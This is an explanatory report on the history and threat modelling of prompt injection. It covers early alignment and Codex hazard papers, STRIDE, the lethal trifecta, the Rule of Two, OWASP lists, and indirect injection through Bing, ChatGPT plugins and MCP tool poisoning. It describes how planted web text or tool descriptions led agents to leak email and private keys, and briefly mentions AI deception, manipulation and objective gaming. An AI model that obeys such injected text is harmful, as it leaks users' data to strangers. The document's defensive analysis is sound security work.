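*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) is about models that respond to people's requests. The DeepMind researchers used "language agents" to mean systems that act only by producing text, so the term did not yet imply a connection to tools. They focused on alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what people want, and considered only harm that results from a mistake by the system's designers.

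They called such a fault a misspecification. A designer can misspecify the training data, the training process, or what the system should do in situations unlike those in training. The paper discusses four kinds of bad behaviour that can result: deception, manipulation, harmful content and objective gaming, in which a system exploits flaws in the goal it was given.

Kenton and colleagues listed the problems they were leaving to others, including malicious use and accidental misuse. In both, the system's user causes the problem. Neither category covers an outsider who hijacks someone else's system, so prompt injection was missing even from the list of exclusions. The section on deception sets aside "people fooling AI systems" in half a sentence and turns to AI systems that fool people. The section on manipulation likewise considers an agent that flatters or threatens a human, or persuades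 a human gatekeeper to give it more freedom.

A paper can reasonably exclude malicious use, but that did not put prompt injection out of scope, because prompt injection is partly the designer's fault. A designer who combines their own text with a stranger's has to decide what the model should do if the stranger's text contains instructions. Leaving that undecided is a misspecification of the third kind, which concerns situations unlike those in training.

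In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 tended to answer nonsense questions with more nonsense, but adding examples of sensible replies to the prompt improved some of its answers without retraining. Kenton and colleagues used this example to show that the model was unreliable in unfamiliar situations. The example also meant that anyone who could add to the prompt could change how the model behaved.

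The paper defined the central problem as making an agent behave "in accordance with what a human wants", and asked whether this should mean an individual, a company, a country or all of humanity. It treated the choice as a matter of ethics, but the choice is also a practical problem whenever a model reads text from two people who want different things. The paper also needed to ask how the agent could tell whose wishes a sentence expressed.

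Kenton and colleagues correctly predicted harmful content, but they expected offensive output to come mainly from biased or inaccurate training data, which was not always the cause. The Remoteli.io bot's embarrassing posts, for example, came from strangers who told it what to write.

### How OpenAI ranked the hazards of Codex

Codex was a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public computer code. It powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers as they type. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, July 2022) describes how OpenAI assessed Codex's risks. The paper adapts hazard analysis, a safety engineering method that lists hazards and ranks them by severity and probability.

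The researchers first tested what Codex could do, because nobody fully understood what language models could do or how they failed. Engineers who analyse the hazards of an aircraft or a power station usually know this about their system already. The tests used increasingly complex instructions. Codex could usually keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It failed to write correct code for programs in which several processes run at once.

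The team next looked for hazards from six sources: applications, alignment, system design, legal oversight, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They gave each hazard one of four severity levels. "Catastrophic", for example, covers death and permanent total disability, while "minor" covers injuries and errors that cause no lasting harm. They also gave each hazard one of five probability levels, from frequent to improbable. They had too little data to calculate exact probabilities, so they used their judgement, informed by the capability tests.

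Severity and probability together give the hazard risk index, a code such as 2B, which determines what the company should do.

| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 2: critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
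| 3: major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
| 4: minor | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

If a risk is unacceptable, the company must stop operations and fix the problem immediately. If it is undesirable, senior managers decide whether to accept it. The team then chose controls for each hazard, estimated the index again with those controls in place, and planned how to check that the controls worked.

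The capability tests mainly affected the probability ratings. The team rated the risk that Codex would help someone build a weapons system as 1E, meaning catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could write code only for narrow, tightly specified tasks.

In another row of their table, a programmer improving some software gives Copilot code that contains a bug, and Copilot continues it with more defects. The finished program may then endanger its users' security and privacy. The team rated this hazard 2B (unacceptable). They proposed tools that scan code for flaws, training to block malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits, and they expected these controls to lower the rating to 2C (undesirable). They planned to check the result through human evaluation and red teaming, meaning authorized attacks on the system.

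Khlaaf and colleagues filed this hazard under alignment because the programmer wanted working code and Codex supplied something else. They assumed that the programmer had written the bug, possibly by accident. But programmers often work on files that other people wrote. If one of those people had planted the bug on purpose, the same row would describe an attack through text that the model reads.

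The paper also warns that Codex might write discriminatory code "if prompted to by comments". Comments are notes for human readers that a computer ignores when it runs a program, but Codex could treat them as requests. The team had therefore noticed that text with no effect on ordinary software could direct a language model, but they considered this only as a source of bias.

The paper does cover hostile users. It recommends watching for people who use "adversarial prompts" to make Codex hold a conversation when it is meant to write code, and refusing to help malicious users write SQL injection attacks. In both cases the attacker is the user, so the first is closer to a jailbreak and the second is ordinary misuse. The paper never describes someone other than the user planting an instruction for Codex to read. However, it includes only a selection of the hazards, and OpenAI's full list may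 have gone further.

Testing capabilities first was a good way to look for new hazards, but the tests measured how complex an instruction Codex could carry out and did not check whose instructions it would carry out. One item on the team's list came close to this question. The team considered whether Codex could write programs with noninterference, a property that keeps the inputs of high-security users from affecting what low-security users see. Codex could not do this, and the team did not ask whether Codex itself kept one person's input from affecting another person's results.

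The paper does not mention prompt injection, though it appeared nearly three months after Preamble emailed OpenAI about the attack. The analysis may well be older than the email, since Khlaaf did the work while at OpenAI and had left by the time of publication.

### The problem of hindsight

A reader who knows about prompt injection will find passages that come close to describing it in almost any long document about language models. Hindsight makes an event look more predictable than it was, partly because the reader notices the few sentences that pointed towards it and overlooks the hundreds that pointed elsewhere. The billboard appears in one sentence of a report of more than 200 pages, and nobody in 2021 had a particular reason to pick it out.

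Adversarial reprogramming shows how misleading such leads can be. It looked like a serious threat in 2018, but when Englert and Lazić reviewed later work in 2022, they found mostly beneficial uses, such as classifying medical images and predicting whether molecules are toxic. A company that had spent 2019 protecting its image classifiers from reprogramming would probably have wasted its money. It would have been hard to guess then that the same goal would later become much easier to achieve in a different kind of model.

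The objection is strongest for the documents from 2021. For most of that year, few people outside OpenAI could use its instruction-tuned models, and a security researcher who worked with BERT could not have found the attack by accident, because BERT does not follow instructions.

The objection that this criticism relies on hindsight is weaker for the Codex paper and the revised Stanford report, which came out in July 2022. By then, OpenAI's instruction-tuned models had been the default for more than five months, and Preamble had already found prompt injection. Preamble's email was private, so the Stanford researchers can't be blamed for not knowing about it, but the discovery shows that people could find the attack with the knowledge and models of the time.

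We can judge a question by whether somebody could have written it without knowing the answer. "Can a user tell the model to ignore its instructions?" fails this test because it already contains the attack, while "Who can write to the text that the model reads, and what can that text make the model do?" passes. Security engineers ask much the same about ordinary programs in threat modelling, a structured review of what somebody could attack in a system and through which inputs. The missing questions about the billboard, the template, the two people's wishes and the source of Codex's instructions are all versions of the second question. Elsayed and colleagues had already urged researchers in 2018 to anticipate goals that attackers had not yet explored.

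A question that passes this test might still not have helped. A reviewer in 2021 could have answered that anyone can write to the model's input, that the worst result is a silly sentence, and that the matter could wait. That answer would have been defensible, because most models were connected to very little at the time.

The four documents also can't show how often the question raises false alarms, because in each one the forecasters missed an attack that did exist. To measure that, reviewers would have to ask the question about new capabilities before release, record every attack they predict, and later count how many turned out to be real.

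## Asking what a new capability exposes before release

Security engineers already have a routine for asking such questions, called threat modelling. A reviewer draws how data moves through a system, marks where it passes from less trusted sources to more trusted parts, and asks what an attacker could do at each of those points. The reviewer then checks how older systems with the same arrangement failed. The reviewer doesn't have to know the attack in advance. In 2025 and 2026, several groups adapted threat modelling to AI agents, and their versions can lead to different conclusions about the same design.

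### Drawing the system

The reviewer usually draws a data flow diagram. It shows the people and outside services that supply data, the programs that process it and the places that store it, with arrows for the data moving between them. The reviewer draws a line, called a trust boundary, across every arrow that leads from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system.

In ordinary software, trust boundaries tend to fall at the connections between components, such as a browser and a server. They are harder to draw for a language model because text from both sides ends up in one sequence of tokens. A single arrow marked "prompt" would hide this, so the reviewer's diagram needs a separate arrow for each party whose text goes into the prompt.

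Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, distinguishes six such parties: the developer, the operator who deploys the agent, the user, other agents, suppliers of models and software packages, and the environment, which includes web pages and anything else the agent reads while it works. The environment deserves the least trust, but most agents treat text from it as highly trusted. Chu traces every attack on tool use in the survey to this misplaced trust.

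*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) recommends treating every memory store as a trust boundary, with checks on what goes in and what comes back out. A reviewer could easily miss this boundary by drawing the agent's memory as an internal part of the agent.

### Four questions

The published procedures differ in wording, but between them they cover four questions:

- Who can write to anything the model reads?
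- What authority does the model hold, and on whose behalf?
- What persists after the session ends?
- Who or what reads the output?

These questions start from who can access the model and what they would gain by doing so, whereas OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex started from what the model could do.

The list of people whose content can reach the model has to include those who never use the product. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) counts any mechanism that could expose the model to an attacker's text or images, such as an email address.

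Authority covers the files, accounts and tools that the model can use. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without determining what it is authorised to do there. For example, an agent with a valid login might still forward a confidential file on a stranger's instructions.

Chu classifies the persistence of attacks by the time between planting and harm. The harm may occur within a single call to the model, later in the same session, or in another session. If an attacker has tampered with the model's training, the harm may occur only when a trigger appears. Attacks that cross sessions are hard to notice because one session's log shows an ordinary write to memory and another's shows an ordinary read.

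An agent's output matters because people and programs may act on it. A person may approve a payment because the agent's explanation sounds convincing, and a program may run the output as code. Willison also counts links and images in a reply as ways for data to leak, since opening a link or loading an image sends a request to someone's server.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy, describes an accident that had happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics about its own use, so the company had given it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the billing records. One customer,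 who had no permission to change the billing file, named it as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

Hardy pointed out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the company gave the compiler its new permission. To notice this, somebody would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file. The same applies when an AI product's capabilities change. Code that reads email may be harmless for years and become dangerous once the assistant can send it, so a review that covers only the new feature will miss the problem.

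The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to keep the two separate. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose which authority it was using, but some applications needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred what he called capabilities, which in this sense are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a token for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the debugging output. A customer without permission to use the billing file would have no token for it.

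His diagnosis applies to language models better than his remedy does. The compiler's programmers knew which file name had come from the customer, so they could attach the customer's authority to it. The experiments with role tags showed that developers can't rely on a language model to keep track of who asked for what, so the software around the model has to determine whose authority applies to each action.

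### Control signals in the telephone network

Another precedent is in-band signalling, where a network sends its control signals over the same channel as its content. In the 1960s, as Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls. John Draper found that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the right note. Other people imitated the tones that signalled coins dropping or those that repair equipment used.

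AT&T changed some tones, made others more complicated and tried to keep them secret. Each change could stop a particular trick, but callers' voices and the network's commands still travelled along the same path. The problem lasted until the company redesigned its switches. Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, carried the commands on a separate channel, so callers could no longer control the network by whistling into the phone.

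Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at (2025), draws the same comparison with language models. A reviewer can use it to predict that each defence against a particular phrasing will stop only that phrasing, and that the class will survive until somebody separates the channels. Prompt injection has roughly followed this pattern so far. Schneier argues that the telephone company's solution is not currently available for language models, because people want the text they supply to change what the model does.

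The precedent did not lead Schneier to the attack, however. The whistle was already a famous story in computer security when he wrote in September 2022 that he had not previously considered prompt injection, and his essay on the comparison came 20 months later. A precedent only helps a reviewer who has described the new system in general enough terms to recognise the match. A reviewer who describes a translation tool as "a program that receives its commands and its data on one channel" is more likely to think of the telephone network than one who describes it as "a program that translates sentences".

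### STRIDE

Microsoft engineers Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE in 1999, and it is still one of the best-known methods of threat modelling. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat. The reviewer goes through a data flow diagram of the system and considers which of the six could affect each part.

| Threat | Meaning | Example in an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as someone else | The assistant takes a stranger's text for the user's request |
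| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | Hostile text distorts a summary |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny an action because there is no proof | The logs do not show whose text caused a reply |
| Information disclosure | Private data reaches the wrong person | A stranger receives the user's mail |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unusable | One message keeps the assistant busy for hours |
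| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers they should not have | A stranger makes use of the assistant's access to the mailbox |

With STRIDE, a reviewer examines parts of a system that nobody was worried about, without needing a catalogue of AI attacks. But prompt injection doesn't fit neatly under any one heading and could appear in every row of the table. Nothing in the six headings suggests that a paragraph of data might act as a command. A reviewer who assumed that the model only summarises text would probably fill the table with threats such as stolen passwords and intercepted traffic.

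There is little evidence on how many real flaws such reviews find. Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a conventional software system. The students listed mostly valid threats but missed more than half of those they should have found. Professionals might do better. Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for AI agents. Even a high score wouldn't show that the method finds new classes of vulnerability, because researchers can only score a review against threats that experts already know how to list.

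### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending the private data out. The remedy is to remove one of the three.

Ordinary users can apply this test, which matters because they now combine tools from different suppliers and no supplier reviews the combination. The test also doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. Willison is suspicious of filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. He lists 14 cases of this kind of data theft in AI products between April 2023 and February 2025. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the data left rather than by stopping the model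 from following strangers' instructions.

The trifecta covers only theft. An agent that can delete files but can't send anything would pass. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widened the test to cover such harms. It lists three properties:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state (for example, by deleting a file or making a booking) or communicate externally.

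An agent may have at most two of these within a session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because "changing state" covered the damage that his own test left out. Posting as simonw (2025) in the Hacker News discussion *New prompt injection papers*, he soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the pair [A] and [C] as safe, although an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Meta's researchers accepted the point and relabelled the diagram.

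Meta presents the rule as a supplement to older principles, such as giving a program no more access than it needs. A design that follows the rule can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. Meta also concedes that the rule will be hard to follow for some of the most sought-after products, such as agents that work in the background, where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive.

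### OWASP's list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a list of ten risks for agents, with contributions from hundreds of people: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply-chain flaws, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory or context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. The list is broader than the trifecta or the Rule of Two and includes advice on mitigation, so it suits a team that wants to know what has gone wrong for others.

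The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* is less suited to finding what hasn't gone wrong yet, because its contributors designed the entries to respond to risks that incidents had already revealed (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The announcement of the list names an incident for six of the ten entries. It names none for abuse of identity, communication between agents, cascading failures or human trust, so the list may be slightly ahead of the public record on those.

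Incident counts can be misleading, as OWASP's separate list for language model applications shows. The August 2026 edition drew on thousands of real incidents, and practitioners again ranked prompt injection first (OWASP, 2026). By raw incident count it would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP attributes this to teams fighting the attack hard, so that fewer successes reach public databases. That may be right, but a minor risk would also produce a low count. Incident counts can't help with a new capability because it has no incidents yet.

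### Frameworks by layer and component

Chu objects to sorting attacks by type because attacks of the same type can need different defences in different places. The survey instead divides an agent into seven layers, each with something the agent tends to trust without checking.

| Layer | What the agent takes on trust |
|---|---|
| Foundation | The model's weights and safety training |
| Cognitive | Its own chain of reasoning |
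| Memory | Whatever it retrieves from storage |
| Tool execution | What its tools return |
| Coordination | Messages from other agents |
| Ecosystem | The packages, models and tools that somebody installed |
| Governance | Logs, as a true record of what the agent intended |

Combining the seven layers with the four timescales gives a grid of 28 cells. The grid is more useful for foresight than a list because a reviewer can see where nobody has looked. Chu placed 116 papers on it, some in more than one cell, for a total of 144 placements. Only nine of those placements were in the six cells that combine the top three layers with the two slowest timescales. Seven cells contained no published defence, and three of those already contained documented attacks.

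One person did all the sorting, and the search excluded most conference talks and company reports, where practitioners often describe new attacks first. The counts are therefore a rough guide to what academics have studied. The grid also has no row for a capability that belongs to none of the seven layers, so that gap would not appear as an empty cell.

Chu also offers a proof that a defence at one layer can't detect an attack at another. The proof assumes that the defence reads only its own layer's data and that the attack appears only in the other layer's data, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Injected text can easily violate these assumptions, since the same sentence may pass from a web page into memory and then into another agent's input.

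Other frameworks sort risks by what agents can do. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker to Society*, use three tiers: agents that reason, agents that act through tools, and agents that work together. They show that a false belief leads to misinformation in the first tier, a wrong action in the second, and widely spreading misinformation in the third. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, use five levels of autonomy, with tool misuse and poisoned memory appearing at the third. Their top level describes agents that don't exist yet, so its risks are guesses.

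Wibowo and Polyzos instead examine an agent's components one by one and argue that every component that adds a capability also gives attackers something to use. They include even components that look like safeguards. For instance, an agent that improves its work in response to criticism may also respond to criticism from an attacker.

These frameworks classify the same attack differently. Zhang and colleagues place indirect prompt injection in the reasoning tier, whereas Chu places it in the tool execution layer. A developer who followed the first would start by protecting the model's reasoning, while one who followed the second would start with what the tools return. Both frameworks lead a reviewer to the right arrow on the diagram, which matters more for foreseeing an attack than the label does.

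### An email assistant in three stages

Suppose a company builds an assistant that reads a user's mailbox and displays plain-text summaries. The company later lets it fetch web pages, and later still lets it send messages. The methods give these results:

| Method | Reads mail | Also fetches web pages | Also sends messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Spoofing and tampering | Adds information disclosure and elevation of privilege | Adds repudiation, and lets a stranger pose as the user to other people |
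| Lethal trifecta | Two of the three conditions | All three | All three, with another way out |
| Rule of Two | [A] and [B]: permitted | [A], [B] and [C]: needs supervision | [A], [B] and [C]: needs supervision |
| OWASP's agentic list | Goal hijacking and exploitation of human trust | Adds tool misuse | Adds abuse of identity, and insecure communication if agents read the messages |
| Chu's layers | Tool execution, and memory if it searches old mail | Adds ecosystem if another supplier provides the browsing tool | Adds coordination if agents read the messages |
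| Zhang and colleagues' tiers | Reasoning | Acting through tools | Acting through tools, or working together if agents read the messages |

At the first stage, anyone who knows the user's address can already write to the model. The worst they can do is distort what the user sees, which could still matter if the user relies on a summary to decide whether to pay an invoice. But if the company let summaries load images from the web, the assistant would meet all three conditions of the trifecta before it could browse.

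Web access brings the largest change. Every page request also sends data, because the address can contain text, and a developer who thinks of fetching a page as only reading may miss this. The assistant can now leak private mail even though nobody gave it a tool for sending messages. Web access also lets the author of any page the assistant visits put text in front of the model, but this adds less risk because strangers could already do that by email.

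Following Meta's example of a travel assistant, the company could let its assistant keep browsing but restrict it to addresses supplied by trusted sources, and block any that the model composes itself. The assistant would then have only [A] and [B] again.

Letting the assistant send messages brings back [C], and Meta describes three ways to deal with this. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes [A]. It could work without real private data, which removes [B] but would make it useless for a real inbox. Or it could restrict [C] by writing only to trusted recipients or by sending a message only after a person has checked the draft. Checking drafts limits the assistant least, but it depends on the user reading them.

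If the company had left web access unrestricted and relied on supervision, the trifecta and the Rule of Two would give no new warning at the third stage, because both count conditions and the count was already three. The danger would still have grown, since an attacker could now send fraudulent messages to the user's friends in the user's name. STRIDE and OWASP's list both cover this threat. A counting rule is therefore a good quick test of whether to stop, but a fuller method is better for finding what the latest change added.

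The Rule of Two also applies to one session at a time, but a hostile email stays in the mailbox until somebody deletes it, and an assistant that searches old mail may read it months later. An assistant could also read untrusted text and save notes in one session, then use those notes while handling private data in the next. Each session may satisfy the rule even though the two together violate it. Asking what persists between sessions would reveal this problem.

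### The translation prompt of 2022

The four questions have short answers for Goodside's translation example. The user, a stranger to the developer, could write to the prompt. The model could only produce text. Nothing persisted, and only the user who had typed the input read the output.

The first answer is enough to find the flaw. A data flow diagram would have shown a stranger's input joining the developer's with nothing to keep them apart, as in the telephone network. The other three answers explain why a reviewer would have ranked the flaw low. The counting rules would not have flagged the application either, because it had untrusted input but no private data and no way to act.

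The Remoteli.io bot, the target of the first well-known prompt injection attack on a live product, could have passed both tests, which were among the best known of 2025. Strangers could write to it and it could post publicly, the pair of conditions that Willison later objected to. But it had no private data to steal, so it lacked one condition of the trifecta. It also satisfied the Rule of Two, unless a reviewer counted the company's Twitter account as a sensitive system. Asking who reads the output would have revealed the problem, because everyone on Twitter could read what the bot posted under the company's name.

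### Whether checklists only record known attacks

A sceptic could say, with a good deal of truth, that these methods are histories of past attacks presented as advice. OWASP's contributors say as much about their own list, and Willison published the trifecta after collecting examples for two years. Neither was available to a reviewer in 2021.

But developers can ask about authority and data flow without knowing the attack. Hardy's article came out more than thirty years before instruction-tuned models, and it could have prompted a reader to ask whose authority a program is using when it acts on a stranger's words. STRIDE and data flow diagrams were also available.

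The reply is right about the questions but too optimistic about the answers. A reviewer who asks who can write to a translation program will answer "the user", and will see a danger only if they realise that the program may obey the text it is given to translate. That would be a strange worry with ordinary software. The diagram will also leave out any capability that nobody has noticed, so reviewers need to combine the questions with tests of what the model does, including things its developer never asked it to do.

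The questions also lead to warnings very often. Access to private data is one of the most common reasons for giving an agent tools, and almost anything worth reading contains text by other people. A reviewer who reports every such combination will be right in principle about nearly every useful agent, but the developer will still have to decide which warnings justify delaying the release.

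## Attacks that came with tool use

The first chance to apply the lesson of prompt injection came within months of the attack being named, when developers began to connect language models to search engines and other software. On its own, a model can only produce text. When OpenAI launched plugins for ChatGPT, it explained that this text may contain useful instructions, but "to actually follow these instructions you need another process". In tool use, that process is the software around the model, which carries out requests the model writes in an agreed format, such as search queries, and adds the results to the text the model reads next.

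With tool use, anyone who writes a document the model fetches can put text into the model's input, and the model's output, which once only appeared on a screen, can send an email or run a program. Together, these changes let a stranger act with the user's authority.

### The warning of February 2023

Microsoft announced a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. Sixteen days later, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) published the first description of indirect prompt injection in *More than you've asked for*, which they later revised and retitled *Not what you've signed up for*. They had built their test applications before Bing's chatbot launched, based on guesses about what future products would do.

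An accidental example had already occurred with Bing's chatbot. A user wrote a critical post about the chatbot and then asked it to look him up. It found the post, and its replies to him became hostile.

The main test application was a chatbot that ran on a GPT-3 model and could search, read web pages, send email and read an address book. Every tool returned prepared content, so nothing reached a real system. In five demonstrations, planted text made the chatbot fetch further instructions, pass on the user's name, take repeated orders from an attacker's server, save hostile text for a later session, and forward an attacker's email to the user's contacts. A sixth demonstration changed the code that GitHub Copilot suggested to a programmer.

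The attacks were unreliable. The model often lost track of the attacker's goal, and the Copilot attack was much less effective in large programs. Greshake and colleagues could not say whether real products were vulnerable, but they expected better models to follow injected instructions more reliably.

A demonstration on Bing's chatbot soon proved them right. It was public by 1 March, when *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* (Willison, 2023) drew attention to it. The May revision of the paper covers tests on the chatbot, which by then ran on the more capable GPT-4. The chatbot usually kept following the injected instructions for a whole conversation, and many of the researchers' prompts worked on the first attempt. It ended the session if a user typed in a known jailbreak, but the same text got through when it came from a web page. Microsoft had apparently placed its filter between the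 user and the model, so text from the web was not filtered.

Greshake and colleagues reported the weakness to Microsoft and OpenAI. They predicted attacks by going through known kinds of cyber threat and asking how each could arise in a model with tools. They sorted the results by threat rather than technique so that the list would still apply when models changed. The list covered theft of information, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service.

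Several of the researchers' more specific predictions came true. They expected attackers to plant text invisible to human readers, use search rankings to lead models to it, and target programmers through software documentation. Criminals did all three in 2026. Other predictions are harder to check, such as governments using injected text to influence what search assistants tell people about politics.

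The discovery gap was 16 days from Bing's announcement, compared with about seven months for direct injection. The 16-day figure somewhat understates the gap, because research systems such as OpenAI's WebGPT had read web pages earlier and companies were already deploying applications with tools. Greshake and colleagues also called it a "grey area" whether the vulnerability was completely new, since people already knew that text could redirect a model. Even so, they warned of the danger before most people had used a model with tools.

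### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023, at first for a small set of users (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT*, 2023). A plugin connected ChatGPT to an outside service, such as a travel site or a user's email. Schneier had already told security readers about indirect injection in a 7 March post, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023).

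OpenAI's red teamers had also found before the launch that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent email. The company therefore released plugins gradually. Its own browsing tool could retrieve pages but not submit forms, and its code-running tool had no internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that the browsing limit reduced some risks but did not eliminate them.

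Fifty-seven days after the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could steal a user's email through plugins. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called it the first working example he had seen of private data being stolen this way. Whoever wrote the page could give the model instructions, which it carried out using the victim's access to Gmail. The model sent out the stolen text inside a request for another web page, so a rule that allowed only page retrieval would not have stopped the attack. Greshake and colleagues had warned of this route in February.

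In December 2023 OpenAI closed part of a similar leak, in which ChatGPT sent data out by loading an image from an attacker's server. The web version began checking whether an image was safe before displaying it. Willison (2023) considered this half-baked, partly because the iPhone app did not yet have the check. OpenAI has since retired plugins.

Plugins also gave outsiders a less obvious way to write to the model. Each plugin's developer wrote one description for people and another for the model, and ChatGPT put the second into the prompt. In September 2023, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner identified this danger through threat modelling in *LLM Platform Security*. They listed what users, plugins and the platform could each do, asked how each might harm the others, and drew on known attacks against websites, phones and smart-home devices. They then examined 268 real plugins, revising their list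 as they went.

One attack on the list was a plugin description containing instructions that take over the session. Iqbal and colleagues noted that a developer could add these after OpenAI had approved the plugin. They also found a real plugin that showed how this could happen, though its developer probably meant no harm. AMZPRO, which helped people write product listings for Amazon, had a description that told ChatGPT always to reply in English. With the plugin enabled, ChatGPT answered in English for the whole session, even when the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin.

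### The Model Context Protocol

Plugins worked only with ChatGPT. On 25 November 2024, the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting any model to any tool (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). In MCP, a program called a server offers tools to applications that contain a model, such as chatbots or code editors. The application gets a list of tools from each server it connects to and gives the model their names and descriptions. Whoever made the server writes the descriptions, which are ordinary prose of any length.

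Anthropic presented MCP as a way to build "secure, two-way connections". The first specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024) described tools as "arbitrary code execution" and required applications to get the user's consent before running one, but acknowledged that the protocol could not enforce this. Its security principles did not mention that a tool's description might contain instructions.

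The security company Invariant Labs reported that possibility on 1 April 2025, 127 days after the launch. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named the attack "tool poisoning" and described it as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. In a test on the code editor Cursor, a tool that was supposed to add two numbers had a description that made the agent hand over the user's private keys. Cursor asked the user to approve the action but did not show what data it would send.

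In a second test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trustworthy email server and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool description made the agent send the user's emails to the attacker through the trustworthy server's tool, so the attacker's own tool never had to run. A server could also change a description after the user had approved it, as Iqbal and colleagues had noted of plugins.

Trail of Bits, another security company, calls the attack "line jumping" because a tool's description affects the model before any tool runs. MCP's main safeguard was the user's consent to each tool call, but by the time an application asked for consent, the malicious description was already in the prompt.

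Both companies recommended "pinning" a tool's description, which means keeping it at the version the user first accepted. Under a later version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, developers should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the protocol still cannot enforce this. In March 2026, the industry group CoSAI (2026) was working with Anthropic and MCP's maintainers on guidance that included protocol changes to close known security gaps.

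### Why the warning about tool descriptions came after launch

A reviewer could have foreseen tool poisoning from existing research. Iqbal and colleagues had described the same attack on plugins 14 months before MCP existed. The reviewer only had to notice that an MCP server's description of its tools reached the model in the same way as a plugin's.

One likely reason for the delay is that MCP's designers had already assumed a worse threat, arbitrary code execution. Most early servers were programs that people installed on their own computers. The author of a malicious program can steal files with ordinary code, so a poisoned description may seem to add little risk. A reviewer who had already listed arbitrary code execution could reasonably have thought that it covered poisoned descriptions too.

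That reasoning fails when the server is remote. The server can't open files on the user's computer, but the agent can, and the server's description can contain instructions to do so. The agent is then a confused deputy. It was also one in the email test, where the attacker used the authority of another company's tool.

Tool descriptions also look like documentation, which reviewers don't usually treat as hostile input. Greshake and colleagues included tool descriptions in their test prompts in 2023, but they attacked the model only through the content the tools returned. In their application, as in most at the time, the developer wrote the descriptions. With plugins and MCP, outsiders began to write them.

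Low use may also have contributed. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, observed that the dangers were becoming clearer as more people experimented with the protocol. This resembles the honeymoon that Clark and colleagues found in ordinary software. The assumption about installed code is the most convincing of these explanations because the wording of the first specification supports it, but none of them is established.

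Willison also objected to treating the problem as a flaw in MCP. An agent connected to a person's WhatsApp account could receive a hostile instruction in a stranger's message even if no server was malicious, so a list of trusted servers would not prevent the attack. He wanted applications to show users each tool's description and alert them if it changed, but he admitted that he did not know how to make tool use safe in general.

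### Who should stop a poisoned description

Most developers connect models to tools through a framework, a library of ready-made code that passes tool descriptions to the model and carries out its requests. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested whether frameworks provide any protection. They combined 11 frameworks, and OpenAI's plain API as a baseline, with 18 models and 45 attacks, and actually ran the tools.

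The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time. In most of these successes, the agent issued the tool call the attacker wanted, without confirmed contact with the attacker's server. In 12.1% of the successes, or just under 3% of all tests, a planted secret verifiably reached that server.

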